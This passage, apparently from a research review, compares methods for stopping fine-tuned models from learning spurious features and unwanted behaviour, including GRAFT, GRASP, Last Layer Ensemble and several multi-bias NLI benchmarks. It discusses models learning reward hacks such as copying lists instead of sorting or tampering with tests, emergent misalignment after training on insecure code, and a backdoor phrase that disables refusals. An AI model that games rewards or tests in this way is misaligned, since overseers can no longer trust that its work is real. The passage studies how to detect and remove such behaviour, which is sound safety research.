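GRAFT's advantage over a frozen inoculation adapter in the Qwen3-32B experiment could come from either absorption or inoculation, because FORGET also learns from the unflagged hacks during training and may become a better inoculator. An experiment could distinguish the two by freezing FORGET partway through training and checking whether RETAIN then starts to learn those hacks.

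Most of these studies leave out labels at random, so the unlabelled examples resemble the labelled ones, which makes generalisation easier. A real monitor, however, tends to miss a particular kind of behaviour. The reversed addition task shows how much worse the result can be when the missed examples differ from the labelled ones.

### Where simpler methods do as well

When Ward and colleagues changed Countdown-Code so that only half of the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting had about the same hack rate and solve rate as GRAFT. Most training environments probably contain many tasks that a model can't hack, so this variant may be more realistic than the original. Inoculation prompting also needs no extra adapters, though someone has to find a prompt that works.

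Anchor training alone did better than GRAFT on the two other programming benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved and the average percentage of hidden tests passed on LeetCode.

| Training | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.5 | 28.7 |
| GRAFT | 68.9 | 31.3 |
| GRAFT without routing | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Anchor tasks only | 75.1 | 46.4 |

The LeetCode comparison favors training on the anchor tasks alone, because those tasks came from LeetCode. But this training also gave the best result on HumanEval, and hacking did not increase on either benchmark. A developer who has enough hack-free tasks of the right kind may be better off training only on those. The anchor tasks helped only slightly on Countdown, so GRAFT remains useful when the target tasks are the ones that allow hacks.

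Anchor training may not always be necessary. On Countdown-Code, GRAFT without it had a hack rate of 0.4% and task performance of 77.8%, close to the full method. In the small environments, however, leaving it out lowered task performance to near zero in two cases and below the base model's in a third.

Deleting FORGET can also delete useful skills, because honest answers update both adapters and some of what the model learns from them is stored in FORGET. Ward and colleagues give this as one possible reason GRAFT often does worse than a reward penalty on the tasks themselves. Earlier versions of routing had a similar drawback. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, its loss on general subjects rose as much as it would have with about 5% less training.

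GRAFT has another weakness that the penalty doesn't. Because hacks keep their reward, the model may come to produce only hacks, leaving it no honest answers to learn from. This happened in a version of the sorting task where the model couldn't tell hackable prompts from others. It copied the list every time and never learned to sort. When several monitors are available, Ward and colleagues suggest using some to lower the reward and others to route the gradients.

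### One adapter for every kind of hack

GRAFT sends all flagged behaviour to the same FORGET adapter, so it is not a mixture with one adapter per bias. If a monitor flagged both flattery and tampering with tests, a developer could only remove the two together.

Gradient routing works with several modules. Roland and colleagues gave each category of training data its own module and kept a shared core that is always active. In a small model trained on children's stories, they increased the number of topics from 4 to 20. The model still did nearly as well as an ordinary one on topics whose modules were on, and clearly worse on topics whose modules were off. As the number of topics grew, the model retained slightly more knowledge of a topic when its module was off.

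They also compared combinations of modules for four specialised subjects in a larger model. Performance on virology stayed the same when the other three modules were also on. When LoRAs were trained separately for each subject, switching on all four made performance worse on every subject. This drop supports the concern that frozen inoculation adapters might interfere with one another when simply added together.

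These modules are divided by subject, and each text's label came from its source. To give each kind of hack its own adapter, a developer would need a monitor that can distinguish them. The right adapter would also have to learn the unflagged hacks. Otherwise, deleting only that adapter would leave part of the unwanted behaviour in place.

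## Finding the spurious feature when nobody has named it

GRAFT needs a monitor, an inoculation adapter needs examples of the unwanted trait, and SMoA needs an adversarial set for each bias, so all three depend on somebody already knowing what to look for. When nobody does, a method has to assume some difference between biases and the task, for example that biases are easier to learn or that they affect the weights more strongly.

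### Biases that are easy to learn

A very small model tends to learn the easy clues in a dataset and miss the harder ones, so it can serve as a bias-only model even when nobody has specified the bias. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, use BERT-tiny, which has only 4 million weights. They argue that an ordinary three-way classifier is still a poor bias-only model because its probabilities must add up to 1. If an NLI pair has no word overlap and no negation, the classifier can give entailment and contradiction low probabilities, which leaves a high probability for "neutral" even though no clue points to it.

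They therefore train one yes-or-no classifier, called a bias expert, for each label. The entailment expert gives extra weight to entailed pairs that an ordinary BERT-tiny classifier finds easy, and to non-entailed pairs that it finds hard. A softmax turns the three experts' outputs into one prediction, which a product of experts combines with BERT-base's prediction.

This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 72.6% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 82.7%. The best earlier method listed in the paper reached 71.2% on HANS. HANS accuracy was 67.9% without the yes-or-no split or the extra weights. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 58.1%, while accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs fell 4.2 points. The model still did badly on some shortcuts, getting only 26.4% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right when the hypothesis repeated an unbroken run of words from the premise.

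Each bias expert stands for a label, so it may combine several biases that point to the same label. *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) tries to separate the biases themselves, in image classification. Li, Vo and Nakayama trained a network to recognise digits in pictures with up to seven misleading features, such as the digit's colour or position. Then they tested how easily each feature could be read from each of the network's four blocks. Background texture was easiest to read from the first block, and position and size from the last.

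Partition-and-Debias places an expert after each of the network's four blocks. Each expert has a bias classifier that favours easily learned features and a second classifier that concentrates on images the first gets wrong. A penalty pushes neighbouring experts' bias classifiers to make different predictions, and a gate combines the four debiased predictions. Training uses no information about what the biases are or how many there are.

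The full mixture reached 70.4% accuracy with all seven biases present, each matching the digit in 95% of training images. An ordinary network reached 53.9% and the best competing method 66.9%. Most of the gain seems to come from using features at several depths. Experts after every block reached 67.5% even without the other debiasing steps, while experts after only the last block reached 52.1%. The third expert alone scored slightly higher than the full mixture, at 70.7%, but a user wouldn't know in advance which expert to pick.

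Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs some unbiased training images. Both designs also rely on the bias being easier to learn than the task, so they could suppress a genuine feature that is easy to learn.

### Letting a language model propose the features

To find features for their product of experts, Ravuru and Srivastava show training examples without their labels to a language model and have it write each candidate feature as a short piece of code. The code returns true or false for any example, so they can run it on the whole training set. They keep a feature only if its link to a label holds in two separate parts of the data.

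The next step is to test whether the trained classifier uses the feature. A language model edits examples to remove the feature while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the feature falls, the feature counts as a shortcut. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

The search found ten features in MNLI, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. On CivilComments, the search recovered six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female".

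People can read a feature written as code and judge whether it belongs to the task. But Ravuru and Srivastava point out that such code can't capture biases of style or topic. A persona would also be hard to capture this way, such as the malicious character that a model may learn from training on insecure code.

### GRASP: a throwaway adapter that supplies a direction

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the spurious feature in the weights. Their method, GRASP (GRadient projection of Associated Spurious Patterns), has three stages:

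- Train a LoRA on the data in the ordinary way, so that it learns the task and the spurious feature together.
- Find the strongest direction in the LoRA's change to each weight matrix, then discard the LoRA.
- Train a new LoRA on the same data, removing that direction from every gradient.

The first LoRA is temporary, like an absorbing adapter, but it isn't attached while the second one trains, and it needs no separate data that shows the bias.

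The strongest direction comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes the change to a matrix as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest σ first. Each term measures how far the input points along v and adds a matching amount of u to the output. GRASP keeps the first pair, u and v, both of length 1. If g is the gradient for the same matrix during retraining, GRASP replaces it with

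g′ = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ.

Suppose that the first LoRA changes a 2 × 2 matrix by

ΔW = [3, −0.8; 4, 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its singular values are 5 and 1, and the first pair is u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). During retraining, a batch of examples produces the gradient g = [2, 1; 1, 3]. Then:

- uᵀgv = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2,
- 2uvᵀ = [1.2, 0; 1.6, 0],
- g′ = [0.8, 1; −0.6, 3].

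The new gradient has no component along uvᵀ, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. GRASP blocks only the link from v to u. The second column hasn't changed, so the model can still learn to write along u in response to other inputs.

It also leaves the original weights unchanged, so the model can still use the feature as it did before fine-tuning. Concept-ablation fine-tuning would block that use too. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the aim should be to stop the model from relying more on the feature, because the feature may also help with the task.

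The projection would be exact with plain gradient descent, but they use AdamW, which rescales the gradients and can let some of the blocked direction back into the update. In one experiment across 196 matrices, the component along that direction averaged 72% of the update's overall size after ordinary training and 1.5% with GRASP.

### Three assumptions

The theory behind GRASP divides each example's gradient into a spurious part and a task part. It assumes that:

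- The spurious part pushes in the same direction in every example, and only its strength varies.
- The task is complex, so its average gradient is spread fairly evenly over many directions.
- The spurious push is much stronger than the average task push, because the pretrained model can already partly do the task but doesn't expect the spurious feature to accompany it.

Let u_S and v_S be the true spurious directions, a the average strength of the spurious push, t the size of the average task gradient, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. The first theorem states that

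|u₁ᵀu_S| · |v₁ᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2t/(a√r) − O(τ/(a√N)),

where N is the number of examples and τ limits how much the task gradients vary between them. A left-hand side of 1 would mean that GRASP had found the spurious directions exactly.

If the spurious push is four times as strong as the task push and the task has 16 directions, the middle term is 2/(4 × 4) = 0.125. If we ignore the noise term, the left-hand side is at least 0.875. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task has only one direction, the lower limit is −1, which guarantees nothing.

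A second theorem covers the retraining. Under the same assumptions, the projection removes nearly all of the spurious gradient and at most about 1/√r of the average task gradient, where r is the number of task directions. With 16 directions, that limit is about a quarter.

The mathematics identifies whatever pushes hardest in one shared direction, whether or not it is spurious. If the task is simple and uniform, such as always answering in French, that direction may well be the task, and GRASP would then block what the user wanted to teach. The case for the third assumption is also incomplete. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use an upper bound on the size of a gradient, which supports the claim that the task push is small but doesn't prove that the spurious push is large.

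The first assumption fits a persona that affects every example, but it fits the biases in NLI data less well. Word overlap affects only some pairs, and the few counterexamples have the opposite effect. The words "nobody" and "because" are associated with different labels. None of the GRASP experiments uses such a dataset.

### Insecure code

In the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model with 32 billion weights, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then gave the model 1,000 new prompts and calculated a task score, the percentage of its programs that were vulnerable, so a high score means the model learned the intended task. To measure misalignment, they collected 100 answers to each of eight general questions.

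The table gives two misalignment rates, with and without a filter for incoherent answers. "Labelled direction" uses the same kind of gradient projection as GRASP, but takes its direction from answers that a judge labelled as aligned or misaligned. The two versions of concept ablation also use labels.

| Method | Misaligned, filtered | Misaligned, unfiltered | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
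| Concept ablation, version 1 (PCA) | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, version 2 (SAE) | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With three epochs (passes through the data), GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the ordinary model's task score. It also kept 97% of the ordinary model's improvement over the original model's score of 39.9%.

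With the labelled direction, misalignment came back in the second epoch, perhaps because the model learned the same behaviour in another way. It didn't come back with GRASP. However, GRASP needed a third epoch to reach its best task score, in addition to the training for the discarded LoRA. After two epochs, its task score was slightly below that of the second version of concept ablation.

Stopping training early is a simpler remedy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers saved copies of several models during training on insecure code. Among the runs that became misaligned, the last copy saved before misalignment appeared had learned 93% of the task on average. But a developer has to test for misalignment to know when to stop, so this works only for a problem somebody already suspects.

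### Medical advice and political slant

The other two experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller chat model, and one epoch of training. One dataset contained 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. The goal was to teach the model to give such advice on medical questions without making it misaligned on other subjects, so "adherence" measures how closely the medical answers follow the instructions used to create the data.

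The other dataset contained 2,385 right-leaning and 1,022 neutral posts from financial discussions on Reddit. The unwanted effect was a shift to the right on unrelated subjects such as healthcare and immigration. A judge scored each of 600 continuations 1 if it was right-leaning, 0 if left-leaning, and 0.5 if neutral or mixed.

The two ablation methods in the table remove GRASP's direction from the model's internal vectors, either during training or only when the model is used. Adherence and financial content are scores from 0 to 5.

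| Method | Misaligned, filtered | Medical adherence | Right-leaning score | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not reported | not reported | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation in use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

On the medical data, GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without lowering adherence. The rates are small, though, at roughly 22 misaligned answers before and 4 after. Ablation during training reduced misalignment less but gave better adherence. Ablation during use had the lowest misalignment, but the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

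On the political data, GRASP reduced the rightward shift from 0.137 to 0.061. It also had a better content score than ordinary fine-tuning. But all the fine-tuned models gave worse financial answers than the original model, so this experiment doesn't show that GRASP preserves a skill learned in training. A model that had learned less from the Reddit posts would also have stayed closer to the original on both measures. Blocking a random direction, or the second-strongest one, would help rule this out, but the results include no such control.

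### Is the strongest direction the spurious one?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that one direction dominated the updates in both small-model experiments. It accounted for 60% of the variance on the medical data and 63% on the political data, and the first singular value was on average more than twice the second. This fits their assumptions but doesn't show what the direction represents. The insecure-code result is better evidence, since blocking the direction removed the misalignment and preserved most of the task performance.

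In other models, the strongest directions often represent skills the developers wanted. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examined the top 20 directions per matrix in several public chat models and found signs of training in mathematics, emoji use and prompt writing for image generators. They also studied a model with a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches off its refusals. The direction they used to illustrate the backdoor was the twelfth-strongest in its matrix, so GRASP's top direction would not have captured it in that matrix.

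*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a case where GRASP would probably block the task. Researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, to recognise flowers. The strongest directions then corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers".

For some of the dataset biases in this report, the shortcut may lie in the weakest directions of the fine-tuning update instead. In *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026), Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned three language models on classification tasks such as MNLI, QQP and CivilComments, then deleted the weakest directions of each update and kept the strongest. This narrowed the gap caused by the shortcut in every case, by up to fivefold on CivilComments, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They didn't find this pattern in LoRA updates, so the result doesn't directly contradict GRASP, but it makes GRASP's assumption doubtful for ordinary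 dataset biases.

A similar intervention has failed even for emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found four directions for a reckless persona in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the weight gradients left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. Removing them from the internal vectors during training lowered it from 27.7% to zero, but the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour in the training data.

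The difference may arise because Nadaf took the directions from the original model's internal vectors, while GRASP takes them from the update that fine-tuning produced. In an experiment closer to GRASP, Nadaf blocked eight directions derived from the updates of models that had become misaligned. That lowered the misalignment rate from 22.6% to 20.9%, a far smaller reduction than GRASP's.

A user can't tell from GRASP alone whether it has blocked a bias or part of the task. One could read inputs that strongly activate the direction, much as Zhong and Raghunathan do to investigate what a model has learned. Finding the direction would still need no labels, but somebody would have to judge what it represents.

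### Several spurious features

The main version of GRASP removes one direction per matrix. In an appendix, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the theory to a persona with k directions. The extended method would project the gradients off the top k singular directions.

The guarantee depends on the weakest of these directions. If s is its strength relative to the strongest, the error in the recovered set of directions is at most ε/(1 − ε), where

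ε = t/(as√r) + a noise term that shrinks as N grows.

The error is the sine of the largest angle between the true and recovered sets, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (useless). Suppose t/(a√r) = 0.05 and the noise is negligible. With one direction, the error is at most about 0.05. If a second direction is a tenth as strong, ε rises to 0.5 and the bound on the error becomes 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees that GRASP finds both.

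Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest choosing k by looking for the largest relative drop between neighbouring singular values. With values of 12, 10, 3 and 2.5, the ratios are 1.2, 3.3 and 1.2, so k would be 2. They recommend checking that the drop appears in the same place across many matrices or training runs. But the drop doesn't show whether the first two directions are two biases or one bias and a skill the model should keep.

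The extension also assumes that the k directions appear together in fixed proportions in every example, which is usually not true of separate dataset biases. The proof relies mainly on the average gradient, so it could probably cover such biases too, but rare ones would be hard to find. A bias that appears in a tenth of the examples contributes only a tenth as much to the average as an equally strong one that appears in all of them.

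Using a single direction can fail even when both biases are common. If they are equally strong, the top direction may be an even blend of the two. Blocking it would then remove only half of the push towards each bias.

No experiment tests the extension. All three use only the top direction, and each targets one unwanted trait.

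## Tests in which several biases appear together

Most adversarial sets target one shortcut, so a better score doesn't show what the model relies on instead. In NLI, training BERT against one bias sometimes lowered its accuracy on tests for another. But those tests contain different kinds of sentences, so it's hard to tell whether a second shortcut caused the drop. A cleaner test puts two biases in the same examples and varies them independently.

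*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a test of this kind for image classifiers. Each image shows a car in the centre, pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The classifier must label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a fireplug or a cow). The two biases are independent, so the background and object both match the car in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test images, all combinations are equally common.

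The table shows accuracy before and after training with SUBG, a method that discards images until the object no longer predicts the type of car. The figures are calculated from the averages and gaps that Li and colleagues report.

| | Object helps | Object misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Background helps | 99.2% → 96.3% | 86.6% → 95.6% |
| Background misleads | 82.2% → 32.9% | 28.8% → 30.7% |

Accuracy rose by nine points on misleading objects but fell by 49 points on misleading backgrounds, to well below the 50% that guessing would give. Someone who tested only misleading objects would therefore conclude that the method works. The drop is also easy to miss on ordinary test data with the training set's mix of images, where accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 93.1% because few backgrounds are misleading.

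A second test, with misleading backgrounds, would reveal this trade-off. But even the two tests together would not cover the case in which both cues mislead (the bottom right cell), where the ordinary model scores 28.8%. It scores above 80% when either cue misleads alone.

### Trades between shortcuts

SUBG's results were not unusual. The next table gives accuracy on data with the same mix as the training set, then the change in accuracy when one or both cues are misleading.

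| Method | Training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| LfF | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| DI, labels for both cues | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

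CutMix, a general-purpose technique that pastes part of one training image into another, halved the loss from misleading objects but tripled the loss from misleading backgrounds. DI uses labels for the background and object in each image. With both sets of labels, it nearly removed these losses but scored 8.6 points lower on the training mix. With background labels alone, the loss from misleading objects grew to 27.0 points.

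LfF and EIIL have no such labels, so they must infer where the shortcuts are. EIIL infers them using a briefly trained classifier, and the result depends on how long that classifier is trained. After one epoch of ordinary training, the classifier's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. EIIL therefore countered mainly the background shortcut when it used one epoch and mainly the object shortcut when it used two, and each time the other shortcut grew stronger.

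Different shortcuts can be easiest to learn at different points in training. This is a problem for any method that treats whatever a model learns first as the bias, including methods that use a very small language model to find unnamed biases in NLI.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. To test whether models use the watermark, the researchers laid a transparent one over every image in the validation set and called the result ImageNet-W.

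When the watermark was present, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models tested. CLIP, which had never trained on ImageNet, also recognised cartons better with the watermark, probably because the web images it trained on include similar examples.

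Researchers can check three shortcuts by using ImageNet-W with existing tests for texture and background. These are separate test sets, so they don't cross the shortcuts with one another as UrbanCars does.

The evidence that reducing one bias increases another is weaker here. Training on images with altered textures reduced the texture gap on one test from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the gain in accuracy on the carton class from the watermark grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that six-point increase represents three images. Many of the other increases that Li and colleagues count as trade-offs are below half a point.

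When only its final layer was retrained, SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, had a gap of 19.8 points on one texture test, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary model of the same design. But its loss from changed backgrounds was nearly twice as large as the ordinary model's, at 10.4 points against 5.4.

### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, is the closest counterpart in vision to a gated mixture of adapters. One network extracts image features, which several output layers share. One output layer trains on unchanged images, and each of the others trains on images with one kind of change, such as a new texture, a new background or an added watermark. A further layer, the shift classifier, learns to recognise which change an image has undergone.

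At test time, the shift classifier works as the gate. If ℓ_d(x) stands for the scores from output layer d, and p(d | x) for the predicted probability of change d, the combined scores are roughly

ℓ(x) = Σ_d p(d | x) ℓ_d(x).

SMoA's gates learn how to divide the work without direct supervision. Here, the researchers know which change they made, so they train this gate to identify it. They also stop the shift classifier's gradient from reaching the shared features, which would otherwise learn to represent the shortcuts.

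On UrbanCars, the method lost only 5.9 points when both cues misled, although each output layer had trained on one kind of change. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it had these effects:

| Measure | Ordinary training | One output layer, all changes | Several layers, no gate | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.39 | 76.03 | 75.82 | 76.25 |
| Loss from watermark | 25.40 | 6.71 | 17.77 | 6.18 |
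| Loss from changed texture | 69.43 | 66.81 | 66.45 | 61.00 |
| Loss from changed background | 5.19 | 5.08 | 4.81 | 3.82 |

The gate matters most for the watermark. Averaging the output layers instead lets the layers trained without watermarks override the one trained with them. A single layer trained on all the changes handles the watermark almost as well as the full method, so separate layers mainly help with texture and background. On a second texture test, which uses drawings and other renditions, the single layer loses fewer points than the full method (52.55 versus 54.89).

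The improvement is limited to shortcuts that someone has identified and can alter in the training images. Changing a cue without changing the correct label is often harder in text than in images.

### Five biases that point to the same answer

In *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) combined five biases in each example of 5-bias, an NLI test. Every example has a hypothesis much shorter than its premise, more than 80% word overlap, high similarity in meaning, a speculative word such as "might", and a man in an occupation associated with men. ChatGPT-4o tends to answer "entailment" when any one of these features is present.

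The researchers filled templates with names, occupations and 200 pairs of phrases. Three of the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The 12,000 examples are split equally among three labels, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 33.3%. The table shows accuracy without examples in the prompt. "Best earlier method" is the highest score among four existing methods for correcting a model's answers, and CMBE is the researchers' own method.

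| Model | MNLI | HANS | 5-bias | 5-bias, best earlier method | 5-bias, CMBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 84.5 | 83.8 | 49.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 75.4 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.9 | 80.8 | 34.2 | 40.3 | 54.8 |

Accuracy is far lower than on HANS, partly because chance accuracy is 33% here and 50% on HANS. The errors are mainly on neutral and contradictory examples, as expected from models that lean towards entailment.

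Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, the premise describes a scholar called Morgan who regularly visits a park, and the hypothesis says that "he" might visit it. The intended answer is "neutral" because the premise doesn't give Morgan's gender. Many people would take "he" to mean Morgan and answer "entailment", so the scores probably overstate how much the models rely on shortcuts.

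Larger models generally did better, but not always. With three solved examples in the prompt, Llama had the highest HANS score of the four models, 89.0%, and the lowest 5-bias score, 42.1%. Qwen, with about a ninth as many weights, scored 43.3% on 5-bias. The models differ in more than size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that models can rank quite differently on a test with one bias than on a test with several.

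CMBE estimates how far each feature shifts a model's answers and subtracts the shift. For a feature b, it averages the model's probabilities over examples that have b and equal numbers of each label, then compares the average with an even split:

E_b = P̄_b − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

If the average were 44% entailment, 22% neutral and 34% contradiction, the estimated effect would be about +11, −11 and +1 percentage points. For an example with several features, CMBE subtracts a weighted sum of their effects from the model's prediction, with a weight λ for each type of bias. The weights come from 90 further examples that each have at least two known features. This avoids estimating every combination separately, but assumes that biases combine by addition.

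The version in the table corrects for four of the five biases, leaving out gender and occupation. When it corrected for only three, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points for the three larger models and by 8.1 for Qwen. All five biases push towards "entailment", so any correction that makes that label less likely will help with all of them. The results therefore don't necessarily show that the method generalises to biases it doesn't correct for. Batch calibration, the best earlier method for ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, corrects for the model's average lean across a batch and doesn't require a list of biases. For ChatGPT-4o, it came within about a point of CMBE.

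A test set in which every bias points the same way can show that their combined effect is large, but not whether there are trade-offs between them, because it has no examples in which one bias helps and another misleads.

In July 2026 the group published a revised version, *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, which includes two test sets, MB-Ben-3 and MB-Ben-5, with three and five biases per example. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that language models have become more robust to single, simple biases, but when they repeated the checks for individual biases with GPT-5.1, most of the old leanings remained. On pairs with high overlap and balanced labels, the model answered "entailment" 43.1% of the time. For men in occupations associated with men, the figure was 58.9%, compared with 36.0% for men in occupations associated with women. OpenAI has since released stronger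 models, whose leanings may differ.

### Balancing biases one at a time

Another way to handle several biases is to rewrite the training data until none of them predicts the answer. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, call their version ICD. A language model first helps to identify the biased features in each task. The goal is then to make the information gain of each feature B about the answer Y zero:

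IG(Y, B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B) = 0,

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In practice, each answer should be equally common among the examples with a given feature. A linear program finds the smallest number of examples to change, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrites them. If negation mostly appears in negative reviews, for instance, the model might change "remembering" to "cannot forget" in a positive one. The last step is ordinary fine-tuning with a single LoRA.

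The researchers compared ICD with Razor, an earlier method that also rewrites text but assumes that bias comes from particular words. Neither method's training data includes HANS or PAWS pairs.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 84.3 | 69.4 | 86.3 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Razor | 84.5 | 70.1 | 85.5 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ICD | 83.8 | 72.3 | 85.7 | 65.3 |
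| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 76.2 | 65.5 | 87.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Razor | 76.3 | 65.7 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ICD | 75.7 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 60.5 |

Razor slightly improved accuracy on HANS and slightly reduced it on PAWS. Sun and colleagues see this as a weakness of methods that depend on prior knowledge, since PAWS tests word order rather than particular words. The drops are weak evidence for this, because they are only 0.3 and 0.5 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 between runs.

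Prior knowledge can also help when it is correct and training uses it directly. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* describes a method that rewards the model for predicting the answer after a correct instruction and penalises it for doing so after a misleading one. The method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2% on medical cases in which the only misleading cue was a wrong suggested diagnosis.

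ICD's gains of 1.5 to 3.4 points are small but consistent. Its score on PAWS is far below SMoA's 92%, but SMoA was trained on PAWS pairs.

However, features that are uninformative individually can still be informative together. Suppose a dataset has 100 examples for each of the four combinations of overlap and negation, and the answer is "entailment" whenever exactly one of the two features is present. Half of the examples with overlap are entailed, as are half of those with negation, so both information gains are zero, yet the two features together predict every answer. Real datasets are unlikely to be this extreme, but weaker patterns of the same kind would also pass ICD's check.

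### Routing examples by the biases they contain

*Beyond Spurious Signals* uses a gate to choose between experts for misleading text and misleading images, and some of its examples need both. The researchers tested it on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, using ordinary collections of social media posts whose biases nobody controlled. To sort the posts, they showed a model only the incidental parts of the text or the image, then compared the probability it assigned to the correct answer with the probability it assigned when shown the full post.

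On sarcasm detection, the mixture raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL, a model that reads text and images, from 86.74% to 88.42%. It was the best method overall, but not for posts in which both text and image mislead. The researchers suspect that subtracting the two biases linearly is too simple.

The gate is also a weak point. Of 145 posts that needed both experts, it sent 129 to neither and only 11 to both. Only about a quarter of the 2,409 posts needed any correction by the researchers' criteria, so a gate that rarely intervenes is usually right. Accuracy would have been 92.40% with a perfect gate, but that is an unrealistic upper limit because such a gate sorts posts using the correct answers, which no real gate would have.

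Each expert is a separate model, and the whole system takes about three times as long to run as one model. The researchers tried replacing the separate models with a mixture of LoRAs to reduce this overhead, but it was less effective at removing bias. They give no figures, so it is unclear how large the difference was or whether the LoRAs were too small.

### Adapter methods and combined biases

The attempt with LoRAs is the most direct test of a gated adapter mixture on examples with more than one bias. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, come close with a different design for models that process text, images and sound. They give each type of evidence, such as meaning, appearance or background, its own LoRA. An instruction such as "ignore the background" then sets the gates:

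W′ = W + Σ_g γ_g(I) ΔW_g,

where ΔW_g is the LoRA for evidence type g and γ_g(I) is its gate value, between 0 and 1, under instruction I.

Chung and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the gates affect the model's prediction. When the instruction was to focus on relevant evidence, the average sensitivity was 0.184 for the relevant LoRAs and 0.071 for the spurious ones. When the instruction was to ignore relevant evidence, it was 0.069 for the relevant LoRAs and 0.153 for the spurious ones. Removing spurious features from the input also changed the model's predictions less than it changed those of an ordinary LoRA model. But these averages combine all the spurious types, so a rise in the model's reliance on a speaker's identity could cancel out a drop in its reliance on the background.

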